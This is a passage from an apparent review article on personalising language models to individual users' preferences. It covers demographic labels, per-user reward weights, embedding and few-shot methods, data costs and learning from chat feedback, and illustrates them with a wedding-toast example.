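| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% |
| Irony | 9.1% |
| Toxicity, with raters' attitudes and behaviour included | 10.6% |
| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election, with attitudes and behaviour included | 71.9% |

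These percentages can correspond to larger gaps between groups than they suggest. If two equal-sized groups choose one of two answers at rates equally far above and below 50%, the variance explained is the square of the gap, so 2.9% would correspond to a gap of 17 points. The low percentages also don't prove that individual records would predict better. The text and the information about the rater together left roughly 25% to 70% of the variance unexplained, and Hu and Collier couldn't tell how much of that was noise.

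They also tried persona prompting with models available in 2023 and found modest gains that varied by model and dataset. On one toxicity dataset, persona prompting raised the share of variance explained by Llama 2 70B's predictions from 17% to 40% but lowered GPT-4's from 56% to 53%. On a set of survey questions, persona prompts worked better the more strongly people's characteristics predicted their answers. Group labels are therefore much more useful for predicting how someone will vote than whether they will find an email rude.

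Another way to test labels is to see whether they add anything once a developer has a person's own judgements. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 people who had each rated between 20 and 120 online comments for toxicity. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Their basic model had a separate layer, or set of adjustable weights, for each person. They added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment with people shuffled into random groups.

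The real groups improved predictions no more than the random ones did. For women, for example, the score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. This shows that group labels add little when a model already has about 22 judgements from the same person, though they may still help when it has none.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both situations. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, an average of 56 each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict individual ratings. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

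When the model predicted how raters it had already seen would judge new texts, demographics helped a little and each rater's identifying number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made almost no difference. For new raters, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions. Their identifying numbers didn't help either, as expected, since the model had never seen those numbers.

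Orlikowski and colleagues then looked at why demographics had helped with familiar raters. The gains came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model seems to have used unusual combinations to identify individual raters. This also weakens the case for more detailed labels, because a label that fits only one person works by identifying that person, and the model still needs their past judgements.

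The advantage that identifying numbers gave supports the third premise and some of the fourth, since something in individuals' records carried over to new texts. But part of what carried over may have been a habit of rating everything high or low, which wouldn't affect a choice between two answers. All five tasks asked for a rating of one text, so they may overstate how much individual records would help a chatbot.

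### Audiences are not demographic groups

An audience is a set of people who share a taste or a setting, whatever their age or country. The groom's old flatmates at a wedding are an audience, and knowing their shared jokes is probably more useful than knowing their ages for predicting which toast they would enjoy.

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) modelled audiences on Reddit, a website made up of communities whose members vote comments up or down. For each of 45 communities, the model had to predict which of two comments had received more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes).

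The researchers first had a large language model rewrite comments to make one quality, such as formality or humour, stronger or weaker while keeping the meaning the same. They used the rewritten pairs to train small models to recognise 19 qualities, of which nine concerned style and manner and ten were values such as tradition and achievement. Another model then learned from the votes how much weight to give each quality in each context. During training, the researchers hid the small models' output more and more often so that the final model could work without them.

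The learned weights fit each community's purpose. AskHistorians, where people ask questions about history, valued long answers. MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following instructions too literally, valued sarcasm. Support communities valued empathy.

Li, Sclar and colleagues report that PrefPalette's average accuracy was 46.6% better than GPT-4o's. The comparison favours PrefPalette because it was trained on the communities' votes, with up to 100,000 pairs available from each, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The result is good evidence that a community's votes contain information a general model lacks, but weaker evidence that breaking preferences into 19 qualities is the best way to use that information. Net votes also depend on things other than taste, such as how early someone posted a comment.

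An audience label, such as the online community where someone is reading, describes the occasion as well as the person, so it can capture differences in preference that demographic labels miss. The same person might upvote a 900-word answer about Roman taxation in one community and, five minutes later, a sarcastic story about a parking permit in another, though her age and education haven't changed.

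PrefPalette also pooled the votes within each community and needed no record of how any individual voted. This weakens the case for using individual-level data to model audiences, since labelled group data may be enough for an audience that already has a name and many recorded votes. The guests at one wedding don't have a group name or a voting history, so the best man would have to describe them.

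### When the panel doesn't match the population

Critics often object that the people who provide preference data are unrepresentative. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, described annotators who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. OpenAI's later models best matched people with a similar profile, though the company hasn't published who rated answers for those models. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that developers almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

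Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from survey research. A developer would first define the population it wants to serve, then set recruitment quotas for each group and advertise in several places to reach people a single website would miss. It could then correct any remaining imbalance by reweighting, which means counting people from under-represented groups more heavily.

Suppose a panel of 1,000 has 800 people under 50 and 200 people over 50, but the population is split evenly. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each older person gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Both groups then count equally, but the estimate depends heavily on 200 people. The standard formula gives the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

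effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The developer has paid for 1,000 people but gets the precision of 640. Reweighting is usually still worthwhile. If 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer the comic toast, the unweighted panel would put support at 53% on average, when the true figure is 50%. Reweighting removes this three-point error and raises the standard error only from 1.6 points to 2.0.

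Reweighting works only if the older people on the panel have the same tastes as older people who never joined. Suppose 45% of all older people prefer the comic toast, but 65% of those who join online panels do. If the unweighted estimate is 57% and the reweighted one is 60%, the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. Recruiting 10,000 people in the same way would narrow the margin of error but leave the bias in place. If nobody over 65 joins, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

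The objection is strongest against claims about averages, such as which toast most people prefer. Learning how one person's choices relate to one another may not require a panel with the same proportions as the population. If one person in 50 loves rhyming toasts, a developer needs enough such people to recognise the pattern, but it matters little whether they make up 2% of the panel or 6%. A developer collecting long records from individuals still has reason to recruit widely, because otherwise these people might not join at all.

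### What group labels are still useful for

Developers need group labels to check whether a model serves some people worse than others. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose A. A model that swaps these rates still correctly predicts that half of the population chooses A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked only the total would miss this error.

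Such checks are limited because smaller groups give less reliable estimates. Occhipinti and colleagues used categories for gender, age, race and education that make 144 possible combinations, which leaves an average of fewer than seven annotators for each. With seven people, an estimate that half of a group prefers something has a standard error of 19 percentage points. The researchers therefore combined no more than two attributes at a time.

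Orlikowski and colleagues say that group averages can serve as a starting guess for new users, who have no history to learn from, but the benefit was negligible when they tested this on new raters. A starting guess can also do harm if the model exaggerates it, as the experiments with Black annotators showed. Labels may be more useful when the subject concerns the group itself. Goyal and colleagues (2022), cited in both Orlikowski papers, found that LGBTQ raters tended to judge homophobic comments as more toxic than other raters did. For a wedding toast, asking the best man who will be there will probably work better than guessing from his age.

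Even a system that learns from individuals needs its accuracy checked for each group. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes models trained on the known opinions of Swiss election candidates, German parties and American voters. The training generally beat the alternatives the researchers tried, but the models were consistently worse at predicting the views of those in the political centre and on the right. The researchers could see this difference only because they knew where each candidate, party and voter stood politically.

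## How a model learns one person's preferences, and how many judgements it needs

If a bride's age, country and religion are poor predictors of which wedding toast she will like, a developer has to learn from her own choices. She may make only a few dozen, which is very little data for adjusting a language model's billions of weights. Personalisation methods differ mainly in how much they use other people's choices to compensate.

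### A separate model for each person

In the simplest method, the developer trains a reward model, or the language model itself, on the bride's choices alone. The developer usually keeps the original model fixed and adjusts a small set of extra weights called an adapter, so they store one adapter per person instead of one full model.

In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate the preferences of 50 famous people who differ on matters such as diet and politics. GPT-4 predicted which of two answers each person would prefer, and human checkers agreed with 78% of its choices. Each celebrity had 100 training pairs, half on questions that person might ask and half on questions that divide people.

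In a test on ten of the celebrities, an adapter trained for one celebrity predicted that person's choices much better than prompting did. On the divisive questions, it didn't help predict anyone else's choices, so a company that relied on adapters would have to train a new one for each customer.

### Personal weights on shared features

A developer can share most of the model and keep only a short list of numbers for each person:

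r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of features, such as brevity and humour, and w_u lists how much person u values each one. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The model learns φ from everyone's data, and only w_u is specific to person u. Li and colleagues describe one version in which φ is the last internal layer of a reward model.

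Suppose the only features are brevity and humour, and the developer knows nothing about the bride, so both of her weights start at 0. Each time she picks one draft over another, let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. With a step size of 1, the usual training method for the Bradley–Terry loss gives this update:

w ← w + (1 − σ(w · d)) × d

The term in brackets is the probability the model had given to the draft she rejected, so a surprising choice moves the weights further.

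| The draft she picks | d (brevity, humour) | Probability the model gave it | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, equally funny | (1, 0) | 50% | (0.50, 0) |
| Shorter and less funny | (1, −1) | 62% | (0.88, −0.38) |
| Same length, less funny | (0, −1) | 59% | (0.88, −0.78) |

The model now predicts an 84% chance that she will prefer a draft that is one unit shorter and one unit less funny than its rival. If the draft is one unit shorter but one unit funnier, the prediction falls to 52%, because the weights on length and humour nearly cancel. Her choices show that she likes short toasts and dislikes jokes, but she has never had to choose between a shorter toast with more jokes and a longer one with fewer.

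The developer could ask her to compare a short, funny toast with a long, sincere one. The 52% would rise to 74% if she picked the short one and fall to 28% if she picked the long one. Repeating her second comparison would leave the figure at 52% whatever she chose, because that comparison always moves the two weights by equal and opposite amounts.

Even well-chosen comparisons are noisy. When choices are close to 50–50, the standard error of a feature's weight is about 2 / √n, where n is the number of comparisons in which the drafts differ by one unit on that feature, independently of their differences on other features. For example, a weight of 1 on brevity means the person picks the shorter of two otherwise equal drafts 73% of the time. After 16 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5, just small enough to distinguish that weight from no preference. After 128 comparisons, it is 0.18.

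The same comparisons can help estimate the weights of several features at once, but not thousands. The last layer of a reward model typically has several thousand features. With 4,000 features, a person's 1,000 choices can provide information about at most 1,000 independent combinations of them. Developers can reduce this problem by starting from the average person's weights instead of from 0, but even then, a model can learn much about the bride only if a few features account for most of the differences between people's tastes.

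### How few features are enough?

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) claim that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals. They took 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o suggest why each winner won. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons, which they merged into 230 categories. They kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data.

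The 89% is a share of the reasons, though, and doesn't measure how people differ. The most common category was clarity, which appeared in 48% of choices, followed by thoroughness at 39% and accuracy at 29%. If everyone likes clear answers, clarity can explain many choices without explaining any disagreement. The categories are also broad, since "clarity" alone merges 474 of the original reasons.

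Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, provide better evidence because they compared annotators with one another. For each pair of answers, they computed the difference between the two embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rebuild each difference from about four features in a fixed list of 32. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how that feature affected people's choices.

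Across seven public datasets, this short list of readable features predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. A full reward model scored 0.77. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, although most of that reflects tastes people share.

Movva and colleagues then used Community Alignment, which has many comparisons from each annotator, to estimate how much each feature's weight varied between people. The weight on layout varied most by far. Annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This is some of the clearest evidence that chatbot users differ in stable ways, because a person's layout preference affects the estimate only if it recurs across conversations.

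Personalising this one feature helped only slightly. Movva and colleagues estimated average weights from the less active annotators, then adjusted the layout weight for each more active annotator using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, the prediction score on the person's remaining conversations rose by 1.1%. Personalising more features might help more, but a developer can choose to leave some out. For example, a developer could let people have paragraphs instead of bullet points without also giving them answers that match their politics.

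Readable features can still be misleading. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured answers that stressed sustainability, even though three-quarters of them identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. If a system inferred from someone's votes that they didn't care about the environment, it could give them worse answers about solar panels.

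### Embeddings, with a fallback for strangers

Li and colleagues avoid naming features at all. Their system learns an embedding for each person, a list of numbers that the language model reads before the prompt, much like an extra word. The embedding has a shared part and a personal part:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

For someone new, the system uses e_0 alone. In personalised DPO (P-DPO), training adjusts the embeddings and the language model together. For each pair, let m(u) be how much further the model has moved towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one, compared with the starting model π_ref:

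m(u) = β log [π(chosen | x, u) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x, u) / π_ref(rejected | x)]

The loss for that pair is then:

−α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(0))

In m(0), the model receives the generic embedding e_0 instead of the person's own. The first term fits the person who made the choice, the second fits people in general, and α sets the balance between them. When α is 1, the generic fallback gets no training of its own. When α is 0 and there is no embedding, the method is ordinary DPO.

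Li and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 23,292 comparisons by the ten most active workers, about 2,300 per worker. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which summary a worker preferred.

| Method | The ten workers | Workers it had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Reward model with embeddings | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.5% | 61.0% |
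| P-DPO | 61.3% | 62.0% |

The improvements were small and about as large for strangers as for the ten workers. The system had no information about the strangers' tastes, so knowledge of individual taste can't explain the gain for them. Some of the gain may be chance. Recording who voted may also help a model find what people have in common, by letting the personal part absorb each worker's quirks. With α at 1, P-DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO for both groups.

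### Guessing from a few choices

This kind of embedding exists only for people in the training data. Other methods train a model to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. In variational preference learning, one network (the encoder) compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses that list to score new answers. Both networks are trained on many users, so the encoder can also process choices from someone outside the training data.

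In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use the language model itself to learn a user's preferences. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), puts a few of one training user's choices in the prompt, then adjusts the model to favour the answer that user picked on a different question. Repeating this across many users makes the model better at working from such examples, an approach known as meta-learning. They trained the model on more than a million simulated preferences because real ones linked to individuals are expensive to collect.

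In the test on film and book reviews, the simulated users differed in how positive and how brief they wanted a review to be. FSPO beat its starting model 78% of the time with four examples and 80% with eight. The next table gives the results for general questions, with 1,500 simulated users and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| A few of the user's choices in the prompt, no training | 63% |
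| Variational preference learning | 67% |
| Ordinary preference training | 72% |
| FSPO | 83% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90% |
| The user's true description in the prompt, no training | 91% |

FSPO's average win rate across the simulated tasks was 87%. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 real people, who made some choices and then compared personalised answers with a baseline on 11 questions. FSPO won 68% of the time against the starting model and 72% against a model trained to imitate varied answers, or about 70% overall.

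That result is well above chance, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from personalization. Ordinary preference training, which ignores who the user is, still beat the starting model 72% of the time with simulated users. The human study didn't include that training as a baseline, so participants may have liked FSPO's answers partly because the answers were better for everybody.

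Simulated users are also unusually easy to predict. When a persona in Singh and colleagues' study was too vague to settle a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the same choice next time. They report that this cut the entropy of the personas' choices, a measure of unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13. That is roughly the difference between users who give the same answer 66% of the time and users who give it 97% of the time.

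This matters a great deal for how many examples a model needs. Singh and colleagues note that N two-way choices can distinguish up to 2^N kinds of user, so eight choices could distinguish 256. That holds only if every choice reflects the person's taste. If a choice does so 75% of the time, as in the wedding-guest example, the most it can convey is:

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

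Eight such choices convey at most 1.5 bits, too little to reliably distinguish even three equally common kinds of user. The developer would need more than five times as many choices from the noisy person as from the perfectly consistent one.

### Putting the person in the prompt

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and list or summarise the person's past choices in the prompt. This needs no training for each user, and people can read a summary and correct it.

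*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) tested giving a model a list of a user's past choices, using 1,000 simulated users. Each user's score for an answer was a weighted mix of the scores from ten reward models, with different weights for each user. The study gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters up to five of the user's choices on similar prompts before it answered a new one. The model did best when given only the answers the user had liked, without the rejected ones.

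Zollo and colleagues found that examples helped a smaller model even when they labelled the answers a user liked least as favourites. All the examples came from stronger models, so the smaller model could improve by copying their general quality. An experiment that compares a prompt containing examples with one that has none can therefore show a gain that looks like personalisation but has nothing to do with the person.

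In a second experiment, the user's past choices concerned unrelated prompts. Zollo and colleagues searched a database of 10,000 other simulated users for the 20 most similar, then used three of those users' choices on related prompts. This worked slightly better than using the user's own history, but only with the best of three similarity measures.

Tang and colleagues tested written summaries on the simulated celebrities. They trained one shared model on many celebrities' choices, putting a summary of that celebrity's background and preferences before each question, then tested it on celebrities it hadn't seen. The model with summaries that GPT-4 had inferred from a few of the person's choices beat the same model without a summary on 68% of 100 questions. A model without this training did no better with the summaries than without them, winning 45% of the time when it had them.

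Shorter descriptions worked better if they were more accurate. GPT-4's summaries averaged about 210 words and predicted choices better than the 7-billion-parameter model's own summaries of about 260 words. Both beat raw examples, which took about 540 words. GPT-4 also chose on the celebrities' behalf and judged the final answers, so its summaries may have had an advantage they wouldn't have with real people.

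In Singh and colleagues' study, putting a true description of the user in the prompt worked as well as any training. But the users were simulated, and a language model made their choices after reading the same description. A real bride's taste in toasts doesn't come from a written description, and any description she writes will leave things out, so the other methods may still be needed.

### Eight methods on the same data

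*When Personalization Meets Reality* compares eight methods on three datasets, and most of the methods use a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In the first dataset, a different reward model simulates each of eight users. In the second, five real annotators judged summaries of Reddit posts. The third has six simulated users designed to have opposing preferences, such as for expert or simple answers. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the methods when trained on the most data.

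| Method | Eight reward models | Five real annotators | Six opposed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled training | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Group preference optimisation | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Separate model for each person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
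| Li and colleagues' embeddings | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Personalisation made a large difference for the simulated users but little for the real annotators. For the annotators, the best method beat pooled training by four points and an existing reward model by three. There was less to gain because each of the five annotators agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Summaries may be a poor test of personal taste, because most readers want the same things from them.

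On the first dataset, variational preference learning has exactly the same accuracy as pooled training for each of the eight users. This result needs checking, because the method may have learned to ignore who the user was, or someone may have copied a row of figures.

Sharing works only when there is enough data to learn what people have in common. On the opposed personas, with 1,000 training samples, the embeddings scored 55% and the separate models 74%. With 10,000 samples, the embeddings scored 83% and the separate models 79%.

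Sharing data across users can also hurt people with unusual tastes. One of the eight reward models standing in for users disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of the pairs. Pooled training predicted its choices 35% of the time, and the embeddings, which had the best average accuracy, did so 57% of the time. A separate model trained only on its own choices reached 71%.

Group preference optimisation, a meta-learning method that takes embeddings of a user's past choices as input, gave the most encouraging result for new users. It reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices from a new simulated user and 85% with 100. This matched separate models trained on far more data, while a model trained on pooled data scored 74%. Two simpler approaches gave little or no improvement over the pooled model. Training it further on the new user's choices gave 71% to 73%, and using the reward model of the most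 similar existing user gave 73% to 75%.

These simulated users never contradict themselves, so 30 is probably too low for real people. Nobody in this comparison tested how quickly a method could learn a new human annotator's preferences.

### What personal training can damage

Training a model on one person's preferences can make it worse at other tasks. *When Personalization Meets Reality* calls this the "personalization tax" and reports losses of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning. Those tests check whether a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two answers, for example one that refuses a dangerous request. Before training on the three datasets, the reward model was right 92% of the time on safety and 84% on reasoning.

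| Training data | Safety, pooled | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, pooled | Reasoning, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reward models | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Five real annotators | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Six opposed personas | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

Pooled training did more damage than training separate models in every case, so the name is misleading. The damage more likely comes from further training on data that has little to do with safety or reasoning, and contradictory votes seem to make it worse. With the real annotators, training separate models did no damage.

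These averages could hide larger losses for some individuals. Tang and colleagues found that the shared model's scores on general tests varied by up to 10% depending on whose summary was in the prompt, and that its reasoning got worse with every celebrity's summary. When they removed the summary, the scores returned to roughly those of the original model. A developer could therefore leave the summary out when a user asks a factual question, such as how many days are left until the wedding.

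### What the judgements would cost

Individual-level data is too expensive for some uses but not others. PRISM-X paid participants £12 an hour for about 52 minutes, or £10.40 each. Each person gave about 128 judgements, so a judgement cost about 8p, excluding the recruitment company's fees. The table applies the same rate to other amounts of data.

| Judgements per person | Time | Cost per person | 1,000 people | 100 million people |
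|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 minutes | £0.65 | £650 | £65 million |
| 30 | 12 minutes | £2.44 | £2,440 | £244 million |
| 128 | 52 minutes | £10.40 | £10,400 | £1.04 billion |
| 300 | 2 hours | £24.38 | £24,380 | £2.4 billion |

£10,400 is a small sum for a company that trains language models. Specialist annotators cost more, but a study would be affordable even at ten times the price. Buying the same record from every user of a popular chatbot would be impractical. Users might answer without payment, but few will spend 52 minutes comparing toasts before the chatbot writes one for them.

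Pooling data across people removes most of this cost. The company pays 1,000 people once, learns from their long records which features matter and which tastes tend to occur together, and then needs only a few choices from each new user. Spread over 100 million users, the £10,400 study costs about a hundredth of a penny per user.

Choosing the questions well further reduces the number of judgements needed. Movva and colleagues improved predictions more by picking conversations in which the two answers differed most in layout than by picking the same small number at random. The advantage was greatest when they had the fewest examples, as is the case when a chatbot has a new user.

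But a developer shouldn't choose questions only by how hard the bride's answer is to predict. A prediction of 52% can mean that the model hasn't learned what she likes or that she doesn't mind either way, and in the second case the question wastes her time. To distinguish the two cases, the model needs to track its uncertainty about each weight as well as its best estimate. It may also be able to learn from her ordinary chats, without asking her extra questions.

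Three minutes is still a long time to spend answering questions for one toast, especially since the personalised models in PRISM-X barely improved on pooled training. If the bride instead typed "short, not too jokey", that would give the model the direction of both weights. The questions are worth her time only if the answers improve many later requests or reveal a preference she wouldn't have thought to mention.

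## What conversations contain that ratings do not

A chatbot might learn the bride's taste without questioning her for three minutes, because people reveal preferences when they ask for a draft, complain about it and try again. Records of such use, called interaction data, come from people who want the toast for themselves, whereas annotators are paid to judge toasts. But the best man is just trying to get a speech written, so a developer has to work out which of his actions reflect his taste.

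| What the user does | What it may show about taste | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The first draft had the wrong tone | The first request left out something important |
| Corrects the answer | He dislikes a joke or a phrase | The draft got a fact wrong |
| Edits the draft before using it | He prefers his own wording | He is adding names or cutting it to three minutes |
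| Gives a reason for disliking it | He has a preference that applies to other requests | The reason concerns this audience, or he made it up afterwards |
| Returns the next week | He liked the last answer | Habit, or the last answer was no use and he still needs help |
| Writes nothing more | The draft was good enough | He gave up or went to another chatbot |

Even praise can be a misleading sign of a good answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people mostly test models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat records. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many tried to get the model to break its safety rules. Users were praising the model to encourage it.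 In WildChat, praise tended to follow good answers to demanding requests.

Return visits have a different problem, which is that users may come back more often than they would like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who finishes a bowl of chips. The host takes this as a sign that the guest wants more and refills it. The guest finishes that bowl too and goes home wishing there had been fewer chips. Treating return visits to a chatbot as a sign that users want more could be the same mistake.

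### What a thumbs-down leaves out

Suppose the best man gets a plain draft and asks for another. The second adds a passage about his late grandmother and the joke about the towel. He clicks thumbs-down, which records only that the second draft was worse, but he also types "less sentimental, keep the joke".

A developer can compare the two signals using the update rule for personal weights. If the second draft has one unit more sentiment and one unit more humour than the first, treating the thumbs-down as a vote for the first draft gives d = (−1, −1) and moves both weights from 0 to −0.5. The model then predicts a 38% chance that he would choose a toast with the joke over the same toast without it.

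His message contains two comparisons. He would prefer the same draft with less sentiment, so d = (−1, 0), and he would prefer to keep the joke, so d = (0, 1). Updating on both gives a weight of −0.5 on sentiment and +0.5 on humour, and the predicted probability that he prefers the draft with the joke rises to 62%. The thumbs-down had moved the humour weight in the wrong direction, and correcting it with votes alone would have taken more comparisons.

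The message still has several possible meanings. "Less sentimental" could mean cutting one adjective or the whole passage about the grandmother. He might dislike sentiment in general, or he might worry that his mother will cry. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) argues that people's words can reveal why they want something, which helps in new situations, but that language is ambiguous about both actions and goals.

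### Training on what users ask for next

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University built a training method around such messages. They first had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations.

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
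| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

By this count, about 36% of follow-up messages contain usable feedback. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. The small sample can't explain such a large gap, so the two teams are probably counting different things as feedback. For example, Liu and colleagues count a request to continue from step 17 as negative feedback, even though the user had just called the answer good.

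Jin and colleagues then had a language model read each user's past conversations and write a persona, a short summary of what that user seems to like. They used the personas in two training methods.

The first, user-guided rewrites, starts from a follow-up that contains feedback. The model uses the feedback to revise its earlier answer, and the revision and the original become a preference pair. The researchers discard the pair if a reward model given the persona scores the revision below the original, and they also filter for general quality. They then train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO, with the persona in the prompt. The aim is for the model's first answer to provide what the user previously had to ask for in a follow-up.

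The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests with no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, the reward model scores them based on the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair. The user hasn't judged any of the answers, so the training depends on how well the reward model predicts what someone with that persona would like.

Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because they did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers. This weakens the link between a user's complaint and the answer before it, since someone who told ChatGPT to be less sentimental might not have had that complaint about Llama's answer.

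The researchers tested the trained models on 100 users with at least ten conversations each, holding back each user's last five. OpenAI's o3 read the user's earlier conversations and compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often each model won when its prompt included the user's persona.

| Training | Better fit with the user | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
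| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 52.5% |

User-guided rewrites raised the overall win rate by 23.6 points, but training with generic rewards raised it by 17.1. Information about the user therefore added about 6.5 points, a little over a quarter of the gain. It added about 8 points on fit with the user, where we would expect it to help most.

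Ten recruits judged some of the results, each comparing answers at 50 points in other people's conversations. They preferred the two trained models to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. Generic training also improves a great deal on the original model, so these figures don't show that the recruits noticed the personalisation.

Most of the gain came from filtering. Training on unfiltered rewrites raised the overall win rate by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after filtering. Filtering therefore helps with noisy feedback, at least by o3's judgement. But a reward model does the filtering, and it can remove responses the user wants. Conventional reward models are poor judges of creative writing, so a similar model might discard the toast the best man was asking for.

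Jin and colleagues also found that training on 1,268 users who contributed a few interactions each gave better results than training on about the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This is evidence against training a model on very long records from only a few people, though ten users is an extreme case. The method still needs enough history from each person to write a persona.

### Why the same feedback can look useless

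Liu and colleagues tested whether users' complaints could improve a model for everyone. They collected 20,000 conversations in which a user seemed dissatisfied and had GPT-4o-mini write better answers, once from the original request alone and once from the request and the complaint. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat conversations. Higher is better, and the two tests use different scales.

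| Source of the training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations, request only | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints, request only | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Conversations with complaints, request and complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Including the complaint improved results on the short questions but made them much worse on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow those requests less closely.

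Some of the noise may also come from the software used to detect complaints. In conversations the researchers had labelled in full, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

The bigger limitation is that these tests don't measure how well a response suits a particular user. If one man asks for less sentiment and the developer trains the model to write less sentimental toasts for everybody, the average score may well fall. That is a good reason not to pool complaints, but we can learn little from it about whether his complaint would help the model write his next toast. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people want different things and leave it to later work to decide whose preferences to follow.

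Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to use. They had models revise answers that had drawn complaints in 1,000 real cases, both with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing the complaint raised the rate at which a large model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and a small model's rate from 26% to 53%.

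They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, and had a stronger language model compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It chose the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Without the complaint, a judge has no reason to prefer the drier toast, because it doesn't know that the best man wanted less sentiment.

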